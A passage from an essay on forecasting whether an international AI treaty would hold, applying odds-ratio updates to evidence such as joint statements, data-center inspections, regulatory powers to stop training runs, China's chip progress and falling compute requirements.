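new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the agreement will succeed / chance if it won't)

A forecaster might start by giving an agreement a 2 percent chance of success, or odds of 1 to 49. Leaders often issue joint statements about AI safety whether or not they intend to limit anything. If a statement is 1.2 times as likely when an agreement will succeed as when it will fail, it raises the estimate to only 2.4 percent. Letting foreign inspectors into a data center is risky for a government that plans to cheat. If governments are ten times as likely to admit inspectors when an agreement will succeed, admitting them raises the estimate from 2 percent to 17 percent.

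Hoffman and Røttingen argued in a 2015 review, as summarized in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, that treaties with social aims need incentives that match the participants' interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalize violations, and well-funded groups that push for implementation. For AI, a law that gives an American or Chinese regulator the power to stop a training run would be strong evidence that an agreement would constrain developers. Miotti reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned about superintelligence and called for binding limits. A group of that size in the US Congress would justify a larger change in the forecast.

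Incentives to comply can weaken as well. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop in which participants imagined a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. In their scenario, China complied in exchange for access to AI chips. They assumed that China was at least five years behind and had not yet matched GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Chinese developers have since passed that level, so access to chips would now give China less reason to comply, and each advance in its own chip production should further lower the estimated chance of compliance.

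Better algorithms should lower it too. Miotti warns that within a few years superintelligence might require so little computing power that nobody could monitor its development. Evidence that small, scattered clusters can train frontier models would therefore count against any agreement that relies on finding large data centers.

Further voluntary pauses would make a limit more likely to hold, because companies would have less reason to exceed it. But the agreement itself would be responsible for less of the restraint, since companies would have shown more of it without an agreement.
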